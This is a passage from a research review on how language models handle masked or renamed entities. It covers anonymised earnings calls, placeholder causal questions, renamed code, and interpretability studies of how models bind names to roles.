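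In a revised version of the study, the researchers measured this loss on 2,488 earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. All the calls took place after GPT-4o mini's training data ended in October 2023, so that data couldn't have included what happened next. The model was given three versions of each transcript: the original, one with numbered labels, and one that a language model had masked and, if the company was still recognisable, paraphrased. For each version, it estimated the chance that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit within a year.

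A score one standard deviation higher went with a 6.1-point higher chance of a real downgrade when the model read the original. The figure was 4.7 points with numbered labels and 4.9 with the other method. Each estimate is uncertain by about a point, so the gap alone isn't decisive. A more direct test puts both scores into one regression:

chance of downgrade = a + b × original score + c × masked score + company details.

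With numbered labels, b was 7.3 points and c was −1.2, which is indistinguishable from zero. The model's verdict on the masked text added nothing detectable beyond its verdict on the original text.

Besides names, the masking hid dates, amounts and percentages, which the original names can't replace. The figure recovered to 5.8 points when the researchers kept only the numbers, and also when they kept only people, organisations and nationalities. It was 4.9 when they kept only places. Hiding names may therefore do little harm in this task if the numbers remain.

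To find out how masking changed the model's judgement, Wu and colleagues had it score ten kinds of credit risk and quote a passage to support each score. Sometimes the model cited a different passage after masking, or none, which they call evidence displacement. For a company's competitive position, only 34% of the original reasons still rested on the same passage when numbered labels replaced the names. In other cases the model cited the same passage but judged it differently, which they call interpretive distortion. The model generally became more pessimistic. The researchers attribute about three-fifths of the lost predictive power to interpretive distortion and the rest to evidence displacement.

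A model may find the right passage and correctly identify which company took on the debt, but still misjudge the passage because it cannot determine whether the debt is large for that company. The loss of predictive power is therefore a poor measure of how well a model tracks roles.

The loss also depends on the task. When the model judged whether a call was good or bad news, masking weakened the relationship between its verdict and the share price's immediate reaction by only about 6%. The loss was even smaller for short news headlines. An abstract for a talk at the University of Chile describes a similar method applied to over 500,000 news articles. Where the masking worked, a model found the same tone in the original and masked versions more than 90% of the time. That is consistent with a modest loss of information. Glasserman and Lin's gain from masking doesn't directly contradict such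 a loss either, because they used an older model, hid only company names and products, and measured returns that an investor could have earned after the news.

### Companies that models still recognise

A placeholder can separate reading from memory only if the model doesn't identify the name it replaces. Models often can identify the name from ordinary prose. GPT-4o mini named the company in 66.9% of Wu and colleagues' transcripts with numbered labels, and in 9.0% of those that had been masked and paraphrased.

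Better-known companies are harder to hide. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that GPT-4o identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft in all of their masked earnings calls. It also recognised a call by Ethan Allen, a much smaller company that sells furniture, and gave the right quarter and year, although the text contained no names, numbers or dates. References to design centres, a retail division and delayed shipments were evidently enough to identify the call.

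Newer models can also recognise companies in masked text. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) gave models masked news and asked them to choose the company from four in the same industry. Three commercial models were right in 62% to 74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%. The researchers write that "masking hides names, not companies". Choosing from a list is easier than naming a company unprompted, and recognising a company doesn't prove that the model used what it knew about it. An open model that chose correctly only 32% of the time showed the same main pattern in its forecasts. Its readings of the news matched how prices moved before the market opened but not afterwards, so recognition is unlikely to explain that pattern.

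Price figures are much harder to recognise than prose. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models trade Chinese shares using only prices, trading volumes and measures calculated from them. With the real stock codes visible, one model recommended buying more of a share because it was a "defensive blue-chip", which it can't have learned from the data. When the researchers replaced the codes and left the figures unchanged, the same model declined to trade in all 25 trials. Ten models tried to identify the shares behind the placeholders, and none was right more than 3.0% of the time. Here the placeholders did separate memory from the data, and the earlier recommendation had come from memory. The figures may have given the model no good reason to buy, so declining to trade doesn't show that it failed to read them.

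### Answers that survive a placeholder

Lopez-Lira and colleagues set two conditions for using masked text to test a model's ability. Knowledge of later events must not affect its answer, and the model must still perform measurably better than chance. If it fails completely, a researcher can't tell whether it lacks the ability or the masking removed something it needed.

A test of role tracking must also ask questions that the text alone can answer. Suppose a document states, "FIRM-1 agreed to buy FIRM-2 for $160 billion." A model should be able to identify the buyer, and a wrong answer would be good evidence that it confused the roles. Whether the price is generous depends on what FIRM-2 is worth, which a model might infer from the company's real name but could only guess from the label.

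As with aliases, an experimenter can check for this by supplying the missing fact, such as FIRM-2's market value of $120 billion before the offer. If the documents were written after the model's training ended, the model can't have memorized the outcome. It may still have general knowledge about the companies, so a gap between named and masked versions may reflect useful background, distraction or trouble with the labels.

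## Renamed variables in causal questions and program code

Suppose that a husband sets the alarm 77% of the time. The alarm rings 76% of the time when he sets it and 26% of the time when he doesn't. Is it less likely to ring than to stay silent? The answer is no, because the overall chance that it rings is

0.77 × 0.76 + 0.23 × 0.26 ≈ 0.645.

With placeholders, X2 sets X3 77% of the time. X3 rings 76% of the time when X2 sets it and 26% when X2 doesn't, and the question is whether X3 is less likely to ring than to stay silent. The calculation is the same as with the original names, and it doesn't require knowing what X2 and X3 stand for. Likewise, a computer program still does the same thing after its variables are consistently renamed. If the renaming is correct, any change in a model's answers must come from the model rather than from lost information, which could explain a change on a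 masked financial report.

### Yes-or-no questions about causes

The alarm question is adapted from CLadder, a collection of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions about causes and probabilities. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced the variables in these questions with placeholders. This had the largest effect on questions about interventions, such as whether drinking coffee makes an alarm more likely to ring. On these, five small models lost 7.6 points on average, and nine models with at least 70 billion parameters lost 6.7.

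The losses depended on the subject. The small models lost 21.3 points on questions about vaccines and 12.1 on questions about smoking, but gained 8.8 on questions about water. They had probably answered partly from what they knew about vaccines and smoking instead of from the figures. CLadder also includes questions with made-up words as variables, and replacing these words with placeholders made no difference on average. This fits that explanation, but the models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing on these questions, so they had little accuracy to lose.

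The models had to answer yes or no immediately, without writing out a calculation. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, lost only 3.2 points, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer.

Faulty renaming may also explain some of the losses. In one question, the program changed "drinking" to X2 but left "drink" unchanged. As a result, the model is given the chance of an alarm for people who drink coffee and then asked about the effect of "X2 coffee".

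### Training on both versions

In *Vernier*, Yu (2026) considers two explanations for the gap. The information needed for the answer may be missing from the model's activations once the familiar words are gone. Or the information may still be there, but later steps in the model use it incorrectly and produce the wrong answer.

To investigate, Yu trained several models on 1,500 CLadder questions in both versions. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to answer y in the everyday version and q(y) the probability in the placeholder version, and let a be the correct answer. Training reduced the quantity

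−log p(a) − log q(a) + ½ Σ [p(y) − q(y)] log [p(y) / q(y)],

where the sum covers "yes" and "no". The first two terms shrink as the model becomes more confident of the right answer to each version. The last is a penalty for disagreement, and it is zero when both versions produce the same probabilities. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 80% in one version and 50% in the other, the penalty is about 0.21.

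The table shows accuracy on 200 questions that the models had not seen in training.

| Model | Everyday words, before (%) | Placeholders, before (%) | Everyday words, after (%) | Placeholders, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 54.5 | 86.8 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.5 | 58.0 | 95.5 | 95.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0 | 51.5 | 94.5 | 94.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 58.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |

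The original gap was less certain than these figures suggest. On 1,000 questions, untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.3% with everyday words and 53.4% with placeholders, a difference of 1.9 points (95% interval −0.6 to +4.4). The intervals for the other three models Yu tested on this larger set also include zero. Before training, these models could barely answer the questions in either form.

Training Qwen2.5-7B on the everyday version alone raised its scores to 85.0% with everyday words and 75.5% with placeholders. Training on both versions without the penalty closed most of the gap, with scores of 88.5% and 87.5%. The penalty added little. But even training without placeholders raised the placeholder score by 21 points, so much of the improvement came from learning how to answer this kind of question.

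### Missing or misread information

Yu first looked for information about the story with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a model's activations. Yu trained the probe on activations at the last token of the everyday version to identify the question's variable name, choosing from 11 common names or "other", and then applied it to the placeholder version. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's accuracy rose from 48.0% before the paired training to 69.5% after. Accuracy should have fallen if the training had worked by making the model discard the story.

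The probe shows that the activations still indicate roughly what a question is about. Even when the alarm is renamed X3, words such as "ringing" and "silent" stay in the text and suggest an alarm. The probe does not show that the activations contain the result of the calculation.

Yu also used activation patching. While the untrained model processed a placeholder question, Yu replaced its last-token activations, about 80% of the way through the layers, with those from the everyday version. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on placeholder questions from 53.5% to 60.5%, close to the 61.5% it scored with everyday words. The patched answer matched the everyday answer on 97% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B, 99.5% for Qwen2.5-14B and 98% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's accuracy hardly changed, though, because the gap between its placeholder and everyday accuracy was so small.

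As a control, Yu copied activations from the everyday versions of other questions into Qwen2.5-7B.

| Source of the activations | Answers matching the everyday version (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The same question | 97.0 | 60.5 |
| A random question | 68.5 | 51.0 |
| Another question to which the model gave the same answer | 96.5 | 62.0 |
| Another question to which the model gave the opposite answer | 17.5 | 41.0 |

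Yu concludes that the models mostly misread information they still held. But the third row shows that activations from an unrelated question worked just as well, provided the model had given that question the same answer. This suggests a simpler explanation. By that layer, the last token may carry little more than "yes" or "no", in which case patching just supplies the answer. The patched activations also come from the everyday version, so they can't show that the placeholder version contained the same information.

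In a stronger test, Yu tried to recover the answer from the placeholder activations alone by fitting a single formula to convert them into the everyday ones. The best of many attempts raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 53.5% to 56.5%, and several made it worse. On logic problems with renamed objects, a similar conversion raised accuracy from 64% to 73%. Misreading is therefore a more convincing explanation for the logic problems than for the causal questions.

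### Where the paired training fails

The training didn't work for every model. Phi-3-mini's gap closed mainly because its score with everyday words fell. The Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters failed Yu's tests and the one with 3 billion passed. Size alone doesn't explain success, though, since Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion. Mistral-7B reached 98.0% and 99.5% on the two versions of CLadder, but its score on a sample of GSM8K arithmetic problems fell from 52.5% to 16.0%. A gentler training setting avoided most of that drop but barely improved the CLadder scores.

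Some models also learned to handle one kind of placeholder better than others. After training with X1 and X2, Qwen2.5-14B scored 92.0% with everyday words but only 77.5% with the labels VAR_A and VAR_B. Training had widened this gap from 8.5 to 14.5 points.

Training on CLadder helped somewhat with CRASS, a set of questions about what would have happened in different circumstances. Qwen2.5-7B's gap shrank from 34.0 to 24.8 points and Llama-3.1-8B's from 40.5 to 31.3. On e-CARE, a test of everyday causes and effects, Qwen2.5-14B's gap hardly changed, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's gap grew.

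However, the answers to CRASS and e-CARE questions may not be recoverable after renaming, because the researchers replaced every noun. In a question about what would have happened if someone had carried an umbrella, replacing "umbrella" with "X1" hides why the person would have stayed dry. This loss of information probably causes some of the remaining gap.

### Summarising and running renamed code

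A function called `total_rainfall` that adds up a list of readings returns 6 when given 1, 2 and 3. Renaming it `f` doesn't change the output, which a reader can still work out from the code. But the reader can no longer tell that the numbers are rainfall readings. A model that predicts the wrong output after the renaming has therefore made an error, but one that gives a vaguer summary may be responding correctly to having less information.

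Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested both tasks in *When Names Disappear*. For summaries, they used ClassEval, which resembles ordinary software and has descriptive names, and LiveCodeBench, which contains solutions to programming competition problems, often with names such as `a` and `n`. GPT-4o scored each summary against a reference, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale of 0 to 100.

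| Model | ClassEval, whole classes | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 → 58.7 | 73.4 → 70.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 → 66.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 83.6 → 78.4 |

GPT-4o recognised one ClassEval program as the game Minesweeper from its original names. After renaming, it described the grid updates line by line instead of identifying the game. This failure is only partly excusable, because a knowledgeable programmer might still recognise the game from its rules. Renaming removed less information from the competition programs, since their original names revealed little and their purpose was often clear from the algorithm.

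On the output-prediction task, the researchers compared four kinds of new name. Neutral names were labels such as `class1` and `var1`. Look-alike names were hard to tell apart by eye. Names from another field included medical terms such as `adrenaline_fd`. Misleading names implied the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds. The table gives the average accuracy of the same four models on the more complex programs in each set.

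| Names | ClassEval, 37 programs (%) | LiveCodeBench, 96 programs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Neutral | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| Look-alike | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| From another field | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Misleading | 81.1 | 87.2 |

All four kinds of renaming lowered the average scores, although they never changed what the programs did. The size of the drop varied widely between models. With look-alike names on LiveCodeBench, Llama 4 Maverick lost 23.8 points and DeepSeek V3 lost 7.5. Differences of a few points on ClassEval may be due to chance, because one program is worth 2.7 points.

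Le and colleagues suspected that the original names helped models recall memorised outputs. They gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model wrongly predicted the output for the old input. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o made this error 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike names and 2 times with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick made it 9, 5 and 3 times, respectively.

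So the names seem to trigger some memorised answers, but lost recall can't be the main cause of the drop. Misleading names reduced recall the most, yet they lowered GPT-4o's score on LiveCodeBench by only 0.6 points, compared with 14.2 for look-alike names. The models more likely have trouble telling nearly identical strings apart, as a person would.

### Misleading names in code

Misleading names can do more harm when a model has to interpret code than when it follows the code's steps. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in programs with names from unrelated programs, and models' answers often shifted towards the meanings of the borrowed names. Names had less effect when a model had to identify a variable's type and the nearby code determined the type. Most of the models in the study date from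 2024 or earlier.

Names are usually good evidence of what code does, so Shen and colleagues don't expect models to ignore them. They object to models relying too heavily on names when the code contradicts them.

*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, a 2026 case study of Claude Opus 4.6, found that the model kept plausible but wrong names when reconstructing deliberately obscured code. A model could keep a wrong name and still understand the code, but the name might mislead the next reader.

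Other evidence suggests that capable models can cope with renaming. *Capture the Flags* (2026) tested models working as agents on security puzzles and found them "highly robust to disrupted names", though an agent that can run a program doesn't have to predict its output. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) found that neutral renaming only slightly reduced how well probes could identify a variable's job, such as accumulating a total.

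### Students and models on the same programs

People also rely on names in code, so a fair comparison has to test people too. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 computer science students to predict the output of short JavaScript and Python functions. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) later gave the same 20 functions to seven small open models. The table shows accuracy for the students and the two best models.

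| | Language | Original names (%) | Meaningless names (%) | Misleading names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | JavaScript | 43 | 21 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | JavaScript | 58 | 58 | 38 |
| SmolLM3-3B | JavaScript | 40 | 45 | 26 |
| Students | Python | 38 | 53 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Python | 70 | 70 | 65 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Python | 50 | 43 | 42 |

In JavaScript, meaningless names halved the students' accuracy, while the two models did worse only when the names were misleading. In Python, the students did better with either kind of new name than with the originals. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original names encouraged hasty guesses. The improvement could also be due to chance, since each student figure is based on only 47 to 67 answers about ten functions. Because the results in the two languages were opposite, the students' average accuracy across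 both barely changed, from 40.5% with the original names to 38.7% with meaningless names and 38.0% with misleading ones.

Models trained to reason tend to find the same programs hard as people do. The rank correlation between human and model accuracy, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty and 0 no relationship, was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the four reasoning models and between 0.02 and 0.10 for the other three. These correlations also cover versions with a scrambled order of execution, so they mostly reflect general difficulty rather than a shared response to names. Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation, although its accuracy, averaged over all prompts and both languages, was at most 6% on any version of the programs.

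The most experienced students scored higher with misleading names (55.6%) than with the original names (40.5%), and no model improved by as much. The 55.6% seems to be based on about 27 answers, so it is weak evidence that experience makes people less likely to be misled by names.

The students' response times are more informative. Correct answers usually took longer than wrong ones when names were misleading, but less time in most other conditions. This suggests that the students who succeeded stopped trusting the names and traced the code. The models showed no such pattern. On a larger set of programs with misleading names, they used about 960 tokens of reasoning for correct answers and 1,010 for wrong ones. As with misleading action names in planning, models may not detect when familiar words call for extra care.

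## How models link names to roles internally

Suppose a text reads, "Ann has the tea. Bob has the jam." To answer "Who has the jam?" correctly whatever the names are, a model needs an internal link between Bob and the jam, called a binding. Researchers have studied these bindings mostly in open models that had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning first.

### Sentences with the roles reversed

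Denning and colleagues asked whether learning to predict words is enough for a model to represent roles. They tested BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, all from 2023 or earlier and none fine-tuned for conversation. In their first experiment, they compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author," with its passive version, "The author was saved by the lawyer," and with a version that reversed the roles, "The author saved the lawyer."

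The researchers compared the models' activations at the end of each sentence (or, for BERT, at a special token that stands for the whole sentence). In all four models, the sentence with reversed roles was more similar to the original than the passive version was. The 117 people who rated pairs of these sentences instead judged the passive version closer to the original. They rated the reversed sentence no closer to the original than a sentence that reversed the roles, used the passive and replaced the main words with synonyms.

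The models may still have kept track of who saved whom. The people were judging similarity, whereas activations at a full stop mainly help a model predict what comes next. Grammar and vocabulary may matter more for that prediction. Information about roles could also occupy a small part of the activations, where a measure of overall similarity would miss it.

In the second experiment, the researchers searched for such a part. They wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 grammatical forms, including "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man." They trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver, then tested it on grammatical forms left out of its training. Accuracy was below 60% for most layers, compared with 50% for guessing. The best layer, a middle layer of GPT-2, averaged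 between 59% and 67% (95% interval), but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the forms in the test. The classifier had evidently not learned a general sign of who the giver was.

Attention heads gave clearer results. An attention head is a component that mixes information from other tokens into the current one, and its weights show how much comes from each. With the best head in BERT, the classifier reached 79% accuracy, and this stayed almost the same however much the grammar of the two sentences differed. In most of the 12 forms, this head linked the verb more strongly to the giver than to the receiver, even when the giver came last. For comparison, 70.3% of the human participants rated sentences with the same roles as more similar, but nobody had asked them to attend to roles, so this figure understates how well people can identify a giver.

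The researchers could run this test only on BERT, because it needed weights in both directions between words, and a token in the other three models can draw only on earlier tokens. They also didn't disable the head to see whether BERT's predictions changed.

### A shared tag for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, did intervene. They mainly studied LLaMA-30B, an early open model, using short texts in which one person lives in the capital of France and another in the capital of Thailand. The model had to name each person's city.

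They propose that the model gives both members of a pair the same abstract tag, which they call a binding ID. In the example, Ann and the tea would share tag 0, and Bob and the jam would share tag 1. To answer the question about the jam, the model looks for the person whose tag matches. They also propose that the model simply adds the tag to its representation of the word:

activations for "jam" = f(jam) + b(1).

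Here f depends only on the word and b only on the pair. Renaming Bob would change f but not b, so he would still be linked to the jam. If models worked exactly like this, they would pass a renaming test as long as they could recognise and reproduce the new name.

One prediction is that an experimenter can replace the word without breaking the link. Feng and Steinhardt took the activations for a country in another text and copied them into the same place in the original, and the model answered as if the original had mentioned the new country. In the example, Ann would now have pie instead of tea, and Bob would still have jam. Another prediction is that the link doesn't depend on the words' positions. The researchers altered the position information so that the two people seemed to have swapped places, and the answers hardly changed.

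The most direct test changes the tags but not the words. The researchers estimated the difference between the two tags, b(1) − b(0), by averaging over 500 samples. They added this difference to the model's representation of the first country and subtracted it from that of the second. In the example, this would give the tea Bob's tag and the jam Ann's tag. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text, adjusted for its general preference for some answers.

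| Change to the activations | First person (%) | Second person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0 | 3 |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0 | 1 |
| Exchange both sets of tags | 97 | 99 |
| Random changes of the same size | 97–98 | 100 |

Swapping one set of tags reversed nearly all the answers, and swapping both restored them. This is strong evidence that the model uses the tags, at least in texts like these. Because the researchers averaged over many names and countries, the tags can't depend much on any single name or country.

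The tags also carried over between topics. In texts with three people, the researchers replaced the original tags with ones from other texts. The model answered 88% of the questions about capitals correctly with tags from the same kind of text, 80% with tags from texts about people and fruit, and 71% with tags from texts about coloured shapes. With random tags it got 31% right, about the same as guessing.

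When another model had to choose between lettered options, it seemed to store each letter together with its option instead of linking them through a shared tag. Where models do use tags, the tags have to be different enough from each other. When the researchers gave two pairs nearly the same tag, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the model could no longer tell the pairs apart.

### Order of mention

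In a list like the one about Ann and Bob, a tag for each pair could be a count, because the second person always goes with the second object. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found such a count in Llama 2 7B and several other open models. Their texts list seven objects in boxes: "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M," and so on. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most. In the middle layers, one direction separated the boxes by the order in which the text mentioned them. They call this count the ordering ID.

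The researchers then moved the activations for "Z" in the question along that direction. Without the change, the model completed "Box Z contains the" with "coffee". One step changed the answer to "stone", the second object in the list, and two steps changed it to "map", the third. Three steps gave "map" again instead of the fourth object, so the number of steps doesn't always match how far the answer moves down the list. In the example, moving the activations for "Ann" one step in the question "What does Ann have?" should change the answer from tea to jam.

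The count isn't just a token's distance from the start of the text. When Dai and colleagues put filler such as "I will find out that" before the list, every later token shifted further from the start, but the boxes' positions along this direction hardly depended on the filler's length.

The direction also put boxes and objects in order when the text mentioned them near each other without saying that one was in the other. It therefore mainly records order of mention, and something else must record how a box and an object are related. Dai and colleagues examined only the activations in the question, so their results don't show how the model builds the count while reading the list.

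Order of mention is a poor guide to roles in ordinary prose. "Emily lent Daniel a novel" mentions the lender first, but "Daniel borrowed a novel from Emily" mentions her last. A model that uses only the order of names can't determine who lent the novel. It also has to use the verb and the grammar, the kind of information Denning and colleagues found in BERT's attention heads.

### Retrieving a character's belief

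To answer a question about what someone believes, a model needs more than a list of who has what. If Ann can't see Bob, she doesn't know that he has the jam. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers such questions. In the paper's short stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character didn't see it filled.

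Researchers describe a process called a lookback, in which the model makes two copies of a small reference. It stores one alongside a piece of information in the story and carries the other forward to the question. When attention matches the two copies, the model retrieves the information.

The model answers the question with two lookbacks. While reading the story, it stores the order numbers of the character and the container at the word for the drink. In the first lookback, it matches these with the same two numbers from the question to get the drink's order number. In the second, it uses that number to retrieve the word for the drink.

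To test this, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on two stories. In the original, Bob gets beer and then Carla gets coffee, so the answer to a question about Carla's drink is "coffee". The second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so Carla comes first and gets tea. They then copied activations from the last token of the second prompt to the last token of the original.

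| Activations copied at the last token | Answer to the original question |
|---|---|
| None | Coffee |
| From one of layers 34–52 | Beer |
| From a layer after 56 | Tea |

"Beer" is the most informative result because it isn't the right answer to either question. In the middle layers, the last token evidently holds something like "the first drink", which is beer in the original story. After layer 56, the model has already retrieved the word, so the researchers copied "tea" itself.

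A third lookback handles what one character can see. When the story said that a character couldn't observe the other's actions, the model answered "unknown". Copying activations from a version in which the character could observe them changed the answer to the drink. Copying activations at the sentence about who could see whom was enough in the early layers, and copying them at the question was enough in the later layers. Between layers 24 and 31, only copying both worked. This fits the ticket idea, because replacing only one half of the ticket leaves the two halves unmatched.

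Prakash and colleagues found similar results with Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B and report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, a separate collection of stories about beliefs. Each main experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly. The results therefore explain how a model succeeds, but not whether a wrong answer comes from a failed lookback or something else.

### Three ways to find the answer

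Tracking people by their order is harder in a list of 20 than in a list of two, because the model must distinguish 20 positions. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models don't rely on order alone in longer lists. They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and identified three ways a model retrieves an answer.

In positional retrieval, the model notes that the jam is in the second pair and retrieves the person from the second pair.

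In lexical retrieval, the model looks for the word that the text has linked to the name or object in the question. If the question is "What does Bob have?", it looks for the object linked to Bob. "Lexical" here refers to retrieval through the queried entity, not to whether the name is familiar, so a model could use lexical retrieval just as well for Velmira as for Bob.

Models need reflexive retrieval because they read from left to right. In "Bob has the jam", the activations at "jam" can include information about Bob, but those at "Bob" can't include information about the jam, which hasn't appeared yet. The model therefore stores a pointer to Bob at the word "jam". When asked "Who has the jam?", it uses that pointer to retrieve "Bob", since it can't search for a person whose activations include the jam.

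All three normally lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of texts in which each leads to a different one. The original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea," and the question is what Tim loves. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the last token's activations from the second text into the original, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer.

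| Retrieval | Information copied from the second text | Predicted answer in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The item linked to Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| No effect of copying | None | Tea |

In lists of 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers from Gemma 2 2B, the model studied most closely. Many of the other answers followed the lexical or reflexive signal, and most of the rest came from groups near the position that the copied signal indicated. The model seems to track position in a long list only approximately.

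The researchers combined the three signals in one formula. If the positional signal points to group p, the lexical one to group l and the reflexive one to group r, the score for group i is

score(i) = w₁ × N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ × [i = l] + w₃ × [i = r].

N is a bell curve centred on p. Its width σ varies with the position in the list, as do w₂ and w₃. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. The formula's probabilities matched the model's with a similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means identical. A formula with only an exact position reached 0.44, slightly worse than giving every group the same chance.

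The reflexive signal could have been the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. To check this, the researchers used a second text whose answer was "cod", a word that didn't occur in the original. Copying that text's activations one layer later than usual made the model answer "cod", but copying them at the usual layer didn't, presumably because the pointer had nothing to point to.

These experiments deliberately set the signals against each other, whereas in ordinary text they agree, so the 20% figure is not an error rate. When the researchers made position and one of the other signals point to the same group, the model consistently chose that group.

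Longer texts weaken some of the signals. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical signal was weaker, and information about position had nearly vanished from the first half of the list, except for the first group. This might help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts. However, the filler mentioned no other people or objects, so the test gives little evidence about long stories with many competing characters.

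### The current and the previous entity

Information about one person can also appear in the activations for the next. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, such as being brave or patient. They trained a classifier on the activations at the end of each sentence to predict the traits of every character mentioned so far. Its average accuracy was 29.7% when it could use only one way of reading traits from the activations, 47.0% with two, and 56.3% with four.

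The classifier had learned to read the current character's trait and the previous character's trait from two nearly unrelated directions in the activations. In the example, the activations at "jam" could therefore hold information about Bob as the current character and Ann as the previous one without mixing them up.

The researchers then tested whether the model uses the information about the previous character. In one list, Bob comes just after Alice and David after Carol. In a second version, Alice and Carol swap places, so David comes just after Alice. The researchers copied only the activations for Bob's and David's sentences from the second version into the first. Those sentences are identical in both versions, but the answer to "Who came after Alice?" moved from Bob towards David. The model must have used information about Alice that it had stored in the next person's sentence.

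In another test, the model had to answer the simple factual question of whether anyone in a list was tall. When the researchers replaced the activations for Alice's sentence with those from a version in which she was tall, the model leaned towards "yes". Doing the same for Bob's sentence, whose activations also contained information about Alice's height, had virtually no effect. The information stored there didn't help the model name the tall person either.

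Bogdan and Lindsey suspected that models would struggle when a sentence links two people to the same object. They tested this with "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Models had to complete statements such as "Bob is the one who prepares" without reasoning first. Qwen3-32B did little better than guessing, and larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B regularly made mistakes. Even 75% accuracy is unimpressive, because a model could reach it by storing only one of the two links and guessing the other.

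Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." They also did better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob," which puts the two people after the object. The errors on the original sentence are close to pure failures of role tracking, because the names are common, the text contains the answer and no background knowledge is needed. But that sentence has an unusual construction, so some of the errors may come from its grammar rather than from having to store two links in one place.

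Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in late 2025, mostly succeeded. Their developers don't publish the weights, so the researchers couldn't examine how they did it. The models might store two links at one word or spread them over neighbouring tokens.

### How binding develops in training

Another mechanism works on patterns instead of pairs. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes three groups of attention heads that work in sequence. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, replace each token with an abstract variable based on its relations to the other tokens. In "tea jam tea", the first and third words would get the same variable, giving the pattern A B A. Heads in the middle layers predict the next variable in the pattern, and heads in later layers look up the word it stands for.

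Random strings that repeat in the same positions form the same pattern, so this mechanism could also work after renaming. But recognising that two words are the same is simpler than recognising that one person lent something to another.

Models don't start out with such mechanisms. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) followed a transformer as it learned to work out the values of variables. According to Prakash and colleagues' summary, the model went through three phases, beginning with shallow rules of thumb and ending with a systematic method. A model with too little training, or the wrong kind, might therefore answer many questions correctly without reaching the last phase. This would fit the earlier results in which later training made the same pretrained model either robust or fragile under renaming.

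### When a second step fails

Even a stable representation of an entity doesn't guarantee that a model can reason with it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts involving 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each of the 40,000 single facts had the form "entity, relation, entity". If the facts were about people, two might be that Ann's teacher is Bob and that Bob's home is Paris. The model would then have to answer in one step where Ann's teacher lives.

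The researchers trained the model on all the single facts and on many two-step questions that used only 95% of those facts. The model eventually answered new two-step questions well if the second fact had appeared in other two-step questions, even when the first fact had not. If the second fact had only appeared alone, accuracy stayed near chance, however long the training lasted.

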